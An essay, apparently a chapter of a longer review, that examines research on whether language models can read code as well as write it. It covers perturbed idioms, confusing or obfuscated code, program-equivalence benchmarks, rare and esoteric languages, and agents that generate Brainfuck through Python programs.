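Maveli and colleagues report that models "frequently" pass the forward and backward tasks but fail the combined round trip. They attribute this to inconsistent internal representations. Their main results give separate scores for the four tasks but no rate for this pattern, so it's hard to tell how common it is.

There is also a logical difficulty. Let $x$ be the text and $z$ its correct encoding. If a model encodes $x$ as $z$, and decodes $z$ as $x$, then doing one after the other must restore the text:

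$$x \;\longrightarrow\; z \;\longrightarrow\; x$$

A model that passes both tasks on an item can fail the round trip only if something changes, such as the prompt or the random choices made while sampling.

Allowing five attempts makes such failures much more likely. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of success at each attempt in either direction. Its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is $1-0.7^5$, or 83%, so it appears to be good at both directions. But a single attempt at the round trip succeeds only 9% of the time ($0.3\times0.3$), even if the model's representations are consistent.

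Errors can also accumulate within each direction, as they can across a program's tests in *ReMind*, because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Scores fell on longer inputs, as this would predict. However, isolated slips probably don't explain all the failures. On single attempts at run-length encoding, QwQ-32B was exactly right 32% of the time, and its answers were on average 80% similar to the correct ones. The wrong answers were therefore about 71% similar on average, but an answer with only one miscount in a long list would score much higher. Many wrong answers must have contained several errors, or a larger one, such as stopping early.

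A better test would use short texts and have the model decode its own encoding, whether or not that encoding was correct. If the model encodes the `bbb` in `aaabbbcc` as (b, 2) and then decodes the result as `aaabbcc`, it has miscounted once but decoded correctly. A model with inconsistent rules might instead count only the repeats after the first letter when encoding, turning `aaa` into (a, 2), but treat the number as the full count when decoding, turning (a, 2) into `aa`. If it did this repeatedly on short strings, where there is little to keep track of, accumulated slips would be unlikely to explain it.

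## Rewriting familiar idioms in unfamiliar forms

A model can predict a program's output correctly by recognising a familiar piece of code and recalling what such code usually does. Perturbation tests try to distinguish this from interpretation by changing the code in a controlled way. Renaming a variable throughout a function changes how the code looks but not what it does, so a model that interprets the code should keep its answer. Deleting `iter` from the `zip` idiom changes the result, even though the code looks almost the same, so that model should change its answer. A model that relies on appearance may instead change its answer after the renaming and keep it after the deletion.

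*What can large language models capture about code functional equivalence?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2024) presents a benchmark built on this principle. It transforms Python programs in more than 20 ways, some of which preserve the program's meaning and some of which change it. The published version reports that language models did barely better than older methods that only match text.

A drop in accuracy after a rewrite doesn't prove that a model relies on the code's appearance, because the rewrite may make the code harder for anyone to follow. The most informative tests compare models with people, or are designed so that relying on appearance produces a specific wrong answer.

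### When `len` means `print`

In Python, `len` normally returns the length of something and `print` displays it, but a program can reassign both names. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, exchanged names like these at the top of a program and tested how models expected it to continue:

```
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
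```

The correct continuation is `len(print(x))`, because `print` now measures the length and `len` displays it. The familiar `print(len(x))` would display `x` itself and then crash, because `len` no longer returns a value that `print` can measure.

The test used 1,000 functions from GitHub and compared the probabilities a model gave to the original code, which was now wrong, and to the corrected code. Every model gave the wrong code the higher probability every time. This bias tended to be stronger in larger models in the GPT-3 and OPT families, but it changed little with size in the CodeGen models, which were trained on code.

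Guessing would score 50%, so a score of zero shows that the model consistently favours familiar code. But the test only measures which text the model rates as more probable. Swaps like this are rare, and a programmer who made one might well forget it a few lines later. A model could therefore detect the swap and still assign a higher probability to the usual code.

In a more direct test, chat models were given both versions of a program and had to pick the correct one. Anthropic's Claude models were right 10% to 18% of the time, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time.

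Some later models did no better. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025) reports scores of 1.65% for GPT-4o-mini and 2.80% for GPT-4.1-nano. Asking for reasoning first raised GPT-4.1-nano's score to 14.35%, but GPT-4o-mini's only to 1.90%. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, scored 94.0% on a tenth of the test set. Its reasoning training probably explains much of the difference, though it is also a much stronger model in general.

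### Operators that trade places

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with arithmetic in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. As in the exit-code test by Marinov and colleagues, the prompt gives the formal rules of a small C-like language, and one version swaps the meanings of familiar operators, such as `+` and `-`. Another version replaces the operators with symbols from Caucasian Albanian, a rare script. Unlike in the exit-code test, the model has to give the final value of every variable.

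The table shows accuracy on 162 programs adapted from human-written code, using one of the study's two notations for the rules.

| Model | Usual operators | New symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, with chain of thought | 65% | 27% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95% | 77% | 3% |
| QwQ-32B | 98% | 86% | 7% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 95% | 63% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 79% |
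| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 100% | 98% |

Except for Gemini 2.5 Pro, these models coped much better with symbols they had rarely seen than with familiar symbols that had new meanings. Familiarity from training can therefore make code harder for a model to read. The formal notation probably wasn't the main cause, since most models could match the rules to English descriptions almost perfectly. But the notation did affect some models. QwQ-32B scored 71% instead of 7% when the same swaps were written in the other notation.

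The lowest scores may exaggerate the problem. The median program took 20 steps to run. If a model followed the new rules correctly 90% of the time at each step, and its errors were independent, it would complete all 20 steps correctly only 12% of the time ($0.9^{20}$). A model that scores 3% may therefore follow the new rules quite often but revert to the old ones at some step. On randomly generated programs with a median of 794 lines, swapping the meanings lowered even Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 69% to 39%.

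New symbols aren't always easier, though, since most models in the exit-code test found them harder than swapped ones.

### Code that confuses people

Programmers also misread some perfectly legal code. Here is a line of Java, followed by a clearer version:

```
int R = 3 + V1++;    // confusing

int R = 3 + V1;      // clearer
V1++;
```

If `V1` starts at 5, both versions set `R` to 8 and `V1` to 6. A reader who thinks `V1++` adds one before the sum will expect `R` to be 9. Researchers call small patterns like this atoms of confusion. Experiments have shown they mislead programmers, and each has a clearer equivalent.

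Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, tested whether the same patterns surprise a model. They measured perplexity, which for a single token is

$$\text{perplexity}=\frac{1}{p}$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to that token before seeing it. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and one with a probability of 0.002 has a perplexity of 500.

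One study measured the perplexity of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 72 pairs of Java snippets, each with a clear and a confusing version, and compared it with brain recordings from 24 programmers in an earlier study. Perplexity was significantly higher in the confusing versions. In one pair, where the confusing version contained a decrement (`--`), the highest perplexity in the relevant part of the code was 555, compared with 1 in the clear version. Within the confusing versions, higher perplexity also correlated with a stronger brain response linked to unexpected but plausible sentence endings (a correlation of 0.47). In the clear versions, the correlation was only 0.05 and not statistically significant.

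Abdelsalam and colleagues found that models and people tend to be surprised in the same places in code, and concluded that the two are "similarly confused." But a person can be surprised by an unusual word and still know what it means. Perplexity, which they used to measure the model's comprehension, is a measure of how unlikely the model was to write a token before reading it. They didn't compare perplexity with answers about the code, so their results can't show that surprise led to mistakes.

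*Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (Van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor, 2026), a later pilot study, did look at answers. It used C++ code from three widely used libraries to make pairs of samples, one with an atom and one without. ChatGPT (running GPT-5.3), GitHub Copilot (running Claude Haiku 4.5) and Gemini Flash 3.5 then predicted the outputs.

The largest drop came from numbers written in octal (base 8). In C++, a leading zero makes a number octal, so `013` means 11, but the models sometimes read such numbers as decimals. ChatGPT's score fell from five out of five to two, and Copilot's from five to four. Increments, operator precedence and the comma operator caused no drop for any model, although all three are known to confuse people.

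There were only five pairs per atom, so even ChatGPT's drop from five to two could easily be chance (p = 0.25 on a paired test). The octal result is more credible than this p-value implies, because the mistakes had a common cause that also affected the models' explanations of code. The models explained nearly all the samples correctly, but only 90% of those with octal numbers.

The pilot didn't measure perplexity, so it can't show directly whether high perplexity predicts wrong answers. But a decrement raised perplexity from 1 to 555 in the Java study, and the atom that covers increments and decrements caused no extra errors in the pilot. The two studies used different languages and models, so this is only a hint that a model can correctly interpret code that has high perplexity.

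### Misleading names and flattened code

Obfuscation makes code deliberately hard to understand without changing what it does. In June 2026, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared small language models with 50 computer science undergraduates from an earlier study. Both groups predicted the outputs of 20 short Python and JavaScript functions, each of which came in five versions:

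- the original
- with meaningless names
- with misleading names
- with flattened control flow
- with both flattened control flow and meaningless names

Flattening cuts a function into numbered pieces and puts them in a loop, where a variable decides which piece runs next. For example, this code just calculates `(a + b) * 2`:

```
s = 0
while s < 2:
    if s == 0:
        total = a + b
        s = 1
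    elif s == 1:
        result = total * 2
        s = 2
```

The table gives the scores of the two best models, all the students, and the students with the most programming experience. The other five models never scored above 24%.

| Version | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B | All students | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 45% | 40% | 40% |
| Meaningless names | 64% | 44% | 39% | 44% |
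| Misleading names | 52% | 34% | 38% | 56% |
| Flattened | 57% | 38% | 34% | 40% |
| Flattened, meaningless names | 56% | 33% | 31% | 38% |

Meaningless names barely affected the two models' scores, so the models could apparently work out the outputs without helpful names. Misleading names lowered the models' scores by 11 to 12 points, compared with about two points for the students. Flattening lowered scores by six to seven points for both the models and the students.

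Le and colleagues emphasise that the most experienced students did better with misleading names, while no model improved nearly as much. However, the published percentages imply that these students gave only 27 answers about code with misleading names, 15 of them correct (56%). Their true accuracy could plausibly be almost 20 points higher or lower, so the apparent improvement may be chance.

The models' scores probably understate what they could do, because the scores are averages over 21 prompts, 14 of which called for quick answers. The models are also small, and larger ones may handle misleading names better.

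Using 50 other functions with misleading names, Le and colleagues also measured how strongly each model's surprise at its own output was concentrated on names, and found no consistent link with accuracy. When the misleading names were close in meaning to the originals, accuracy rose from 29% to 39% as surprise went from low to medium. When they were very different in meaning, it fell from 36% to 31%. Accuracy dropped sharply only for the 80 answers in the top fifth on both surprise and difference in meaning, where it was 21%, compared with 32% for those in the bottom fifth on both. Because they measured surprise at the model's own output, their results don't show whether surprise at the code itself, as in the Java study, predicts mistakes.

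### Deciding whether two programs are equivalent

The tests so far mostly involve one program at a time. *EquiBench* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 19 models could tell if two programs always give the same output. It used 2,400 pairs of programs in Python, C, CUDA (a language for graphics processors) and x86-64 assembly (a language close to what the processor runs). Half the pairs were equivalent, so guessing would score 50%.

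According to the preprint, OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest overall, with 82.3%, or about 65% after correcting for guessing. The models did best on pairs that differed only in their variable names, where the top score was 96.5%. In the two hardest categories, the top scores were 63.8% and 76.2%, or about 28% and 52% after the same correction.

Wei and colleagues conclude that models often rely on how similar two programs look. The clearest evidence is in an earlier version of the preprint, which tested 17 models and reported accuracy separately for equivalent and non-equivalent pairs. In each equivalent CUDA pair, the two programs did the same calculation but organised their loops and memory differently.

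| Model | CUDA, equivalent | CUDA, different | Assembly, equivalent | Assembly, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 27.5% | 90.5% | 69.5% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.0% | 94.0% | 57.5% | 99.0% |
| o1-mini | 2.5% | 99.0% | 50.0% | 98.5% |

A model that always answered "different" would score 0% on the equivalent pairs and 100% on the non-equivalent pairs, and o1-mini came close to this on CUDA. High scores on the non-equivalent pairs therefore don't show that a model spotted the differences in behaviour. Mondal's *QuantumSemEval* found that models also reliably recognised non-equivalent pairs of quantum programs but had much more trouble with equivalent ones.

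Small changes can produce the opposite mistake. o3-mini correctly judged one pair of CUDA programs to be equivalent. The researchers then deleted a command that makes parallel threads wait for one another, which allowed some threads to read data before others had finished writing it. o3-mini still called the programs equivalent, and did so again when the researchers deleted a different waiting command instead. When they hinted that something like this was missing, it found both faults and explained them correctly, so it evidently could explain what the commands were for but had failed to detect that they were missing.

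The programs were also difficult for reasons other than appearance. The CUDA programs averaged 437 lines, and one set of C programs averaged 541. Each pair in the C set consisted of a program and a copy with some code removed, and the model had to tell whether the removed code ever ran. Several models scored below the 50% expected from guessing on these pairs, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 38.5%. Length alone should only push a score down towards 50%, so something else about these programs must have misled the models.

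Models can fail on short programs too. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2026) reports that even simple rewrites considerably reduced models' accuracy at judging whether programs are equivalent.

### Writing the same idioms

These results suggest that models both recognise and interpret code, and that recognition can interfere with interpretation. If models could only recognise familiar forms, new symbols should have lowered their scores at least as much as swapped operators did, and meaningless names should have lowered them too. Instead, the models did worst when something familiar suggested the wrong meaning. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored high on the swaps, which shows that some models can overcome this interference, at least in short programs.

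But most of these tests measured only reading. A model that misreads swapped operators may be just as bad at writing code with them, which would mean it has trouble with unusual code in general. Finding a gap between writing and reading requires testing both on the same idioms.

The `len` and `print` experiment comes closer to doing so. GPT-4 usually picked the wrong program, and in a few manual trials it also failed to write the correct one, even with hints. This suggests that both abilities share a weakness, although a few trials aren't enough to compare them.

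In the C++ pilot, ChatGPT and Copilot were also asked to add atoms of confusion to existing code, or remove them, without changing what the code did. The models were generally better at removing atoms than adding them. They had particular trouble adding increments and expressions that depend on operator precedence, though neither made outputs harder to predict. They had trouble both adding and reading octal numbers.

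The models therefore seem better at reading code that relies on increments and operator precedence than at writing it, the reverse of what we would expect from a model that uses idioms it can't interpret. Van de Wetering and colleagues suggest that adding an atom takes a deeper understanding of the surrounding code than removing one. Adding one also leaves the model little freedom, since the code has to keep working and contain one particular pattern. The models may also tend to avoid making code worse. When asked to reuse a variable for a second purpose, ChatGPT returned every sample unchanged.

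A fairer writing test would give the model an ordinary request that suits an idiom and check whether the model uses the idiom correctly without being told to. The same model would then predict what the idiom returns, both in its usual form and after a small change that alters its behaviour. If the model wrote the idiom correctly but predicted the usual result for the altered version, it would be writing code that it recognised but couldn't fully interpret.

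## Programming languages with little training data

Rewriting an idiom makes code in a familiar language look strange to a model, whereas all code in a rare language is unfamiliar because the model saw so little of it in training. The model is presumably worse at both writing and reading code in the rare language, but the two abilities may not be equally affected.

Early evidence on writing code comes from StarCoderBase, an open model from 2023 with public training data. That data came from a collection with 64 gigabytes of Python but only about 1 gigabyte of OCaml and half a gigabyte of Racket and Scheme. *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2024) plotted the model's code-writing scores against each language's share of the data. Languages with a larger share generally had higher scores.

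This correlation doesn't prove that a lack of data caused the low scores, since some rare languages may also be harder. Cassano and colleagues got stronger evidence by adding data. They had StarCoderBase translate documented Python functions into five rarer languages, converted the functions' tests, and kept only the translations that passed. Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of these translations clearly improved the model's code in all five languages, even though the languages were no easier than before. Training longer on the existing code could make the model worse. Each new example was a function with a description, much like the problems used to evaluate the model, so part of the improvement may have come from practice at the task.

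### When a language is almost absent

*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, on Gleam and MoonBit, two general-purpose languages so new that models had seen almost none of their code. The table gives the number of GitHub repositories in July 2025 and the share of 227 hard problems that the models solved at the first attempt.

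| Languages | Repositories per language | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Python, Java | 18.7 to 21.5 million | 59% to 89% |
| R, Lua, Haskell, Julia, Racket | 22,200 to 981,000 | 27% to 84% |
| Gleam, MoonBit | 400 to 2,900 | 0% to 1% |

The scores don't fall in proportion to the data. Racket has about a thousandth as many repositories as Python, yet no model scored below about 27% in any language in Racket's group. Gleam has about an eighth as many as Racket, and the models solved almost nothing in it. The difference in what the models had seen was probably larger, because only 560 Gleam and 7 MoonBit repositories existed in March 2024, the latest known training cutoff among the models. The models had no documentation in this test, so a score of zero shows that they hadn't already learned the language, but they might have done better with help.

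Continued pre-training on the little code available helped most, raising scores to about 15%. It works best on a base model, which hasn't yet learned to follow instructions. Giagnorio and colleagues therefore taught the base model the new language, then added the difference between the usual instruction-following model and its base:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{base, further trained}}+(\theta_{\text{instruct}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

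Here each $\theta$ is a full set of parameters. The combined model solved more than 25% of the problems after learning from only 2,159 Gleam or 262 MoonBit repositories.

### Learning an invented language

Even a new language leaves some code on the web. Bannihatti Kumar, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Syntax Without Semantics*, removed that uncertainty by inventing PyLang, which looks like JavaScript but has very few features. It has no `for` loops and almost no built-in functions apart from `print` and `len`. Python can add up a list `a` with `sum(a)`, but PyLang needs a loop:

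```
total = 0;
t = 0;
while (t < n) {
    total = total + a[t];
    t = t + 1;
}
```

The grouping idiom is impossible in PyLang, which has neither `iter` nor `zip`.

Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on solutions to 2,250 programming problems. One copy of each model learned from PyLang solutions and another from Python solutions to the same problems. The table shows how the copies did on 352 test problems.

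| Model | PyLang syntax errors, before and after | PyLang solved, before and after | Python solved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 100%, 4.5% | 0%, 36.1% | 47.7% |
| 8B | 94.6%, 4.2% | 0%, 38.6% | 57.4% |
| 32B | 77.2%, 2.5% | 7.4%, 47.2% | 63.6% |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated syntax errors, but the PyLang copies still solved 12 to 19 percentage points fewer problems than the Python copies. Several other training methods failed to close the gap. One narrowed it for the largest model, which scored 50.6% in PyLang and 52.0% in Python, but mostly by lowering its Python score.

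PyLang's missing features explain some of the gap, which was 36 to 39 points on the 31 problems whose Python solutions rely heavily on built-in functions and 12 to 17 points on the 238 that need few of them. Even those 238 problems can take more code in PyLang, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain all of the remaining gap.

Without fine-tuning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 87.5% of the problems in Python and 16.5% in PyLang with the language's full specification in the prompt. Adding sample code raised the PyLang score to 40.3%, and adding a rule against nested indexing such as `a[i][j]` raised it to 58.0%. According to an AI judge, the model's PyLang solutions used the same algorithm as its Python solutions about 79% of the time, almost as often as its Java solutions did. Its PyLang code often failed because it used `for` loops or called functions that PyLang doesn't have, although the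 prompt listed these restrictions.

Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues conclude that models can work out a solution but can't express it in an unfamiliar language. This conclusion fits Sonnet 4.5 better than the models they trained. On 58% of the problems that the 8B model solved only in Python, it had used a different algorithm in PyLang. They also found that the PyLang and Python copies of this model had very similar internal representations, but that isn't surprising, because both copies started from the same model and learned from the same problems.

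Despite its title, *Syntax Without Semantics* tested only whether models could write PyLang. The language has no `for` loops, so a writer has to avoid them, along with every other Python habit it doesn't allow. A reader doesn't need to remember these restrictions, because valid programs already follow them. Its remaining features, such as variables, conditions and `while` loops, work much as they do in other languages. A model that can read JavaScript could therefore presumably read PyLang with little training, even while its own PyLang programs kept failing.

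### Five esoteric languages

Unlike PyLang, which is unfamiliar but ordinary, esoteric languages are strange by design. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, March 2026) tested five models on 80 problems in five such languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. The table shows the most problems that any model solved in each esoteric language, along with the number of GitHub repositories tagged with the language's name. Python has 684,596 such repositories.

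| Language | How it works | Tagged repositories | Most solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight commands change a row of memory cells | 2,028 | 5 |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks count | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | Commands sit on a grid and run in any direction | 86 | 9 |
| Unlambda | Everything is a function applied to a function | 25 | 1 |
| Shakespeare | Programs take the form of plays | 11 | 2 |

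GPT-5.4 had the best result, solving 9 of 80 problems (about 11%) when it could revise its program up to five times after seeing the interpreter's feedback. Every prompt included documentation for the language. Adding three solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average, which could easily be chance. No model solved a problem outside the easiest quarter, which includes tasks such as adding two integers.

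GPT-5.4's programs failed differently depending on the language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most programs ran, and 35% to 60% of the failures ran to the end but gave the wrong output. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its attempts were invalid and never started. Sharma and Chopra attribute this difference to the amount of training data. They say a model with a little exposure to a language learns to write valid code but makes mistakes in what the code does, while a model with even less exposure can't write valid code at all.

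The repository counts don't quite fit, since Whitespace has more repositories than Befunge-98. The languages also differ in how easy it is to write an invalid program. Brainfuck treats every character other than its eight commands as a comment, so almost any text with matching square brackets is a valid program. Shakespeare has strict rules about which characters are on stage when someone speaks. GPT-5.4 may have made fewer syntax errors in Brainfuck simply because fewer are possible.

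When writing Whitespace programs, models added visible text, such as an introduction in English, even when told to output only spaces, tabs and line breaks. The benchmark's interpreter rejected this text. According to the instructions for a later study of the same languages, Whitespace ignores visible characters, so a more lenient interpreter might have accepted a few more programs, but probably not many, because the spaces in an English sentence would still count as commands.

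The contrast with Python doesn't separate the effects of scarce data and difficulty either. Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty alone can't be the cause, because AI systems have solved olympiad problems and made mathematical discoveries. But a simple sum in Brainfuck is hard for a different reason than a proof is, because it requires no insight, only a lot of error-free bookkeeping. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that proving their explanation would require an invented language and models with different amounts of exposure to it.

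### Python programs that write Brainfuck

Three months later, GPT-5.4 solved almost all of the same problems. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six coding agents on four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. The agents could edit files, run other programs, and test their code in the language's interpreter any number of times. They could submit a solution to each problem up to three times. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved.

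| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

GPT-5.4 missed one of 320 problems, a score of 99.7%. Five of the six agents scored lowest, or tied for lowest, in Brainfuck, although it has by far the most public code of the four languages. All six scored highest, or tied for highest, in Whitespace, in which no model had solved any problems in March. Among languages this rare, the amount of public code is a poor predictor of which will be hardest for an agent.

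The strongest agents often avoided writing Brainfuck themselves. In Brainfuck, `>` and `<` move to the next or previous memory cell, and `+` and `-` add or subtract 1. The commands between square brackets repeat until the current cell is zero. The program `>[-<+>]` therefore adds the second cell to the first. If they start at 2 and 3, the loop does this:

| Times through the loop | First cell | Second cell |
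|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 |

A longer program may use dozens of cells, and one `>` too many puts every later step in the wrong place. The agents wrote Python programs that kept track of the position and produced the Brainfuck for them. A much simplified version might look like this:

```
code, position = "", 0

def go_to(cell):
    global code, position
    step = cell - position
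    code += ">" * step + "<" * -step
    position = cell

def add_into(source, target):
    global code
    go_to(source)
    code += "[-"
    go_to(target)
    code += "+"
    go_to(source)
    code += "]"
```

In Python, multiplying a string by a negative number gives an empty string, so `go_to` writes only the arrows it needs. Cells are numbered from zero, so calling `add_into(1, 0)` produces `>[-<+>]`. Then calling `add_into(7, 2)` produces `>>>>>>[-<<<<<+>>>>>]`, without the agent having to count the arrows.

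Opus 4.6 wrote the first three programs by hand, none longer than 115 characters, but changed its method at the fourth problem, which was to add two integers. Brainfuck reads a number one digit at a time, and a cell can hold only values from 0 to 255, so the program has to handle carrying and minus signs itself. Opus 4.6's hand-written attempt had 1,884 characters and failed. It then wrote a Python generator that produced a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed every test, and it reused the generator's functions on later problems.

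If a model writing that program directly had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each character, it would get the whole program right only about 9% of the time. A hand-written program could be much shorter, but a model could still fail most of the time even if it knew what every command does.

To test how much the generators mattered, Sharma and colleagues made the two strongest agents write Brainfuck directly. Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. The generators didn't have to be in Python. With JavaScript generators, the two agents solved 63 and 77 problems, and with Rust generators, 55 and 79.

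The ban on generators also took away the agents' command line. They could no longer run a short script to check a calculation or find a bug, which may explain some of the drop. Even so, by writing directly they solved far more than the five Brainfuck problems the best model had solved in March.

Sharma and colleagues next tried to pass the strategy on to three weaker agents. Some runs included written advice to build a generator, test it and reuse its parts. Others included the same advice and a library of Python code, taken mostly from Opus 4.6's work. The library had functions for tasks such as allocating cells, doing decimal arithmetic and printing numbers, but no solutions to the test problems.

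| Agent | Brainfuck: alone, advice, library | Befunge-98: alone, advice, library |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12, 12, 64 | 64, 66, 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5, 8, 53 | 11, 15, 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4, 3, 7 | 4, 5, 4 |

Advice barely helped any of them, while the library greatly helped Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. Sharma and colleagues infer that these two agents lacked the ability to build the tools, rather than the idea of building them. But the library contained much of the Brainfuck knowledge they needed, since another agent had already worked out how to do arithmetic and print numbers in the language. An agent can call the library's functions correctly without knowing why the Brainfuck they produce works.

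GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 had to build such functions themselves. To write `add_into`, for example, an agent needs to know that the loop empties the source cell and that keeping the original value takes an extra cell. The interpreter can expose a misunderstanding, but the agent still has to correct it. The models' success is good evidence that they understood the commands and how to combine a few of them.

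It is much weaker evidence that they could read Brainfuck. A programmer can write a compiler, which turns ordinary code into machine instructions, without being able to say what a page of its output does. Similarly, an agent could generate a correct 24,500-character program but fail to predict what it prints for a particular input. Most of what makes the program intelligible, such as the names of cells and functions, exists only in the Python.

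### Where reading comes out ahead

All of these studies measured only how well models write code, as is common in research on code. According to *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, a recent review found that 86 of 156 code benchmarks measure code generation.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *How Proficient Are Large Language Models in Formal Languages?*, tested both directions. They used three languages for querying large databases of facts: SPARQL, which is widely used, and KoPL and Lambda DCS, which are more specialised. In KoPL, the question of how many animated films came out after 1940 becomes:

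`FindAll().FilterYear(publication date, 1940, >).FilterConcept(animated film).Count()`

In the writing test, a model turned questions into queries, and in the reading test it did the reverse. Because a question can be worded in many acceptable ways, Liu and colleagues scored the reading test indirectly. They trained a parser, a small program that turns questions into queries, on the model's questions and compared it with a parser trained on questions written by people. The closer the two parsers' scores, the better the model had presumably understood the queries. The table shows the results for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that is now very old but was the best they tested.

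| Language | Reading: parser trained on the model's questions | Parser trained on people's questions | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| KoPL | 88.1 | 90.6 | 41.6 |
| SPARQL | 73.8 | 74.7 | 22.5 |
| Lambda DCS | 79.0 | 95.2 | 10.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that models are much better at understanding these languages than at writing them. The size of the difference means little, because the reading score is the accuracy of a separate parser trained on many questions the model wrote. The SPARQL parser was especially able to score well with poor training questions. It scored 68.1 when trained on questions from another model, FLAN-T5-XXL, that Liu and colleagues describe as almost unintelligible. A simpler parser's scores better reflected who wrote the questions. It scored 7.0 with FLAN-T5-XXL's questions, 21.7 with text-davinci-003's and 28.1 with people's.

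The direction of the difference is more believable, because the writing test gave more help. Its prompts contained as many examples as would fit, while the reading prompts had only three. The reading examples were very similar to the query being tested, so a model might have copied their wording. To check this for KoPL, Liu and colleagues replaced them with short descriptions of what each function does, sometimes with a few fixed examples. The resulting parser scored 62.7, compared with 84.6 for one trained on people's questions. The model therefore relied partly on similar examples but could still make some sense of KoPL without them.

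The two tasks also differed in ways that favoured reading. The reader got a query with all its names filled in, while the writer had to produce the exact names that the database uses. Putting likely names in the prompt greatly improved the model's SPARQL. And the reader replied in English, the language the model knew best. These differences suggest when the gap between writing and reading is likely to reverse:

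| | Writing Python, then predicting its output | Writing KoPL, then putting it into English |
|---|---|---|
| The writer must produce | Any working program, in a familiar language | A correct query, in an unfamiliar language |
| The reader must produce | One exact output | Any clear question with the right meaning |
| Likely to be easier | Writing | Reading |

Peyrichou's argument about formal grammars is consistent with both columns, because the task that allows more choices is likely to be easier. A model writing in a rare language has fewer choices in practice, because many of the forms it tends to produce are invalid.

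Reading won't be easier in every rare language, however. Someone who has never seen KoPL can guess a lot from function names such as `FilterYear` and `Count`. Brainfuck has no names, and even a short program can take many steps to trace. With the rules in the prompt, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini correctly traced at least 95% of short programs in the language described earlier that uses symbols from a rare script. Sonnet 4.5 solved only 16.5% of problems in PyLang when given only the specification. The models and tasks differ too much for a proper comparison, but these results fit the idea that rules in a prompt help reading more than writing.

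### The amount of code and the text around it

Models write a language better when they have seen more code in it. Adding training code in a rare language improved the scores of StarCoderBase and of the models trained on Gleam and MoonBit. A model can also reuse some of what it learned from common languages, which may be why models score much better on Racket than its share of public code would suggest.

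The amount of training code can't fully explain the gap between writing and reading, because models often misread Python programs that they wrote correctly, despite training on large amounts of Python. The text around the code may also matter. In a typical Python file, a comment comes before the function it describes, and on a forum the question comes before the code that answers it. Predicting such text gives a model practice in turning descriptions into code. The model gets much less practice in predicting what code does step by step, because people rarely publish records of programs running.

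Models probably have difficulty reading Python partly because their training lacks records of running programs. The clearest evidence is an experiment in *CWM*, where adding such records to the training of an 8-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy at predicting CRUXEval outputs from 44.6% to 73.9%. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, barely changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%. This doesn't show that the records had no effect on writing, because fixing software involves much more than writing short functions and the model had further training before that test.

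The order of descriptions and code in the training data could matter because of an effect called the reversal curse. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. The models could complete the sentence when given its beginning, but couldn't answer when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. A model trained mostly on descriptions followed by code might likewise learn to write code from a description without learning to describe code.

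The analogy with the reversal curse is limited, because the curse affects facts that a model must recall from training. When Berglund and colleagues put the fact in the prompt, models could use it in either direction. A model reading code has the code in its prompt, and if it has learned the rules of the language, it can work out what the program means even if it never saw a description of that program in training. Results on the database languages are also evidence against the order of text being the main cause. Training data for these languages normally pairs a question with the query that answers it, which should favour writing, but models did better at reading.

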